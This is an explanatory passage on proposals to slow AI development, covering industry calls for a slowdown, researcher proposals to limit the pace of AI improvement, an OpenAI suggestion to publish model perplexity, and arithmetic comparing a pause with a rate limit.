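People could also decide to slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic had already asked for a way to slow or pause development worldwide that everyone could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed limits on how much AI systems may improve within a set period, Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* reported.

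Such a limit needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed that companies publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. By the basic calculation, a limit could matter more than a short pause. If AI doubled the pace of progress, a million-fold gain would take about three years. A one-year pause would extend that to four years, and a limit that held companies to the old pace would extend it to almost six. If AI made progress 20 times as fast, the gain would take 15 months with the pause and still almost six years with the limit.
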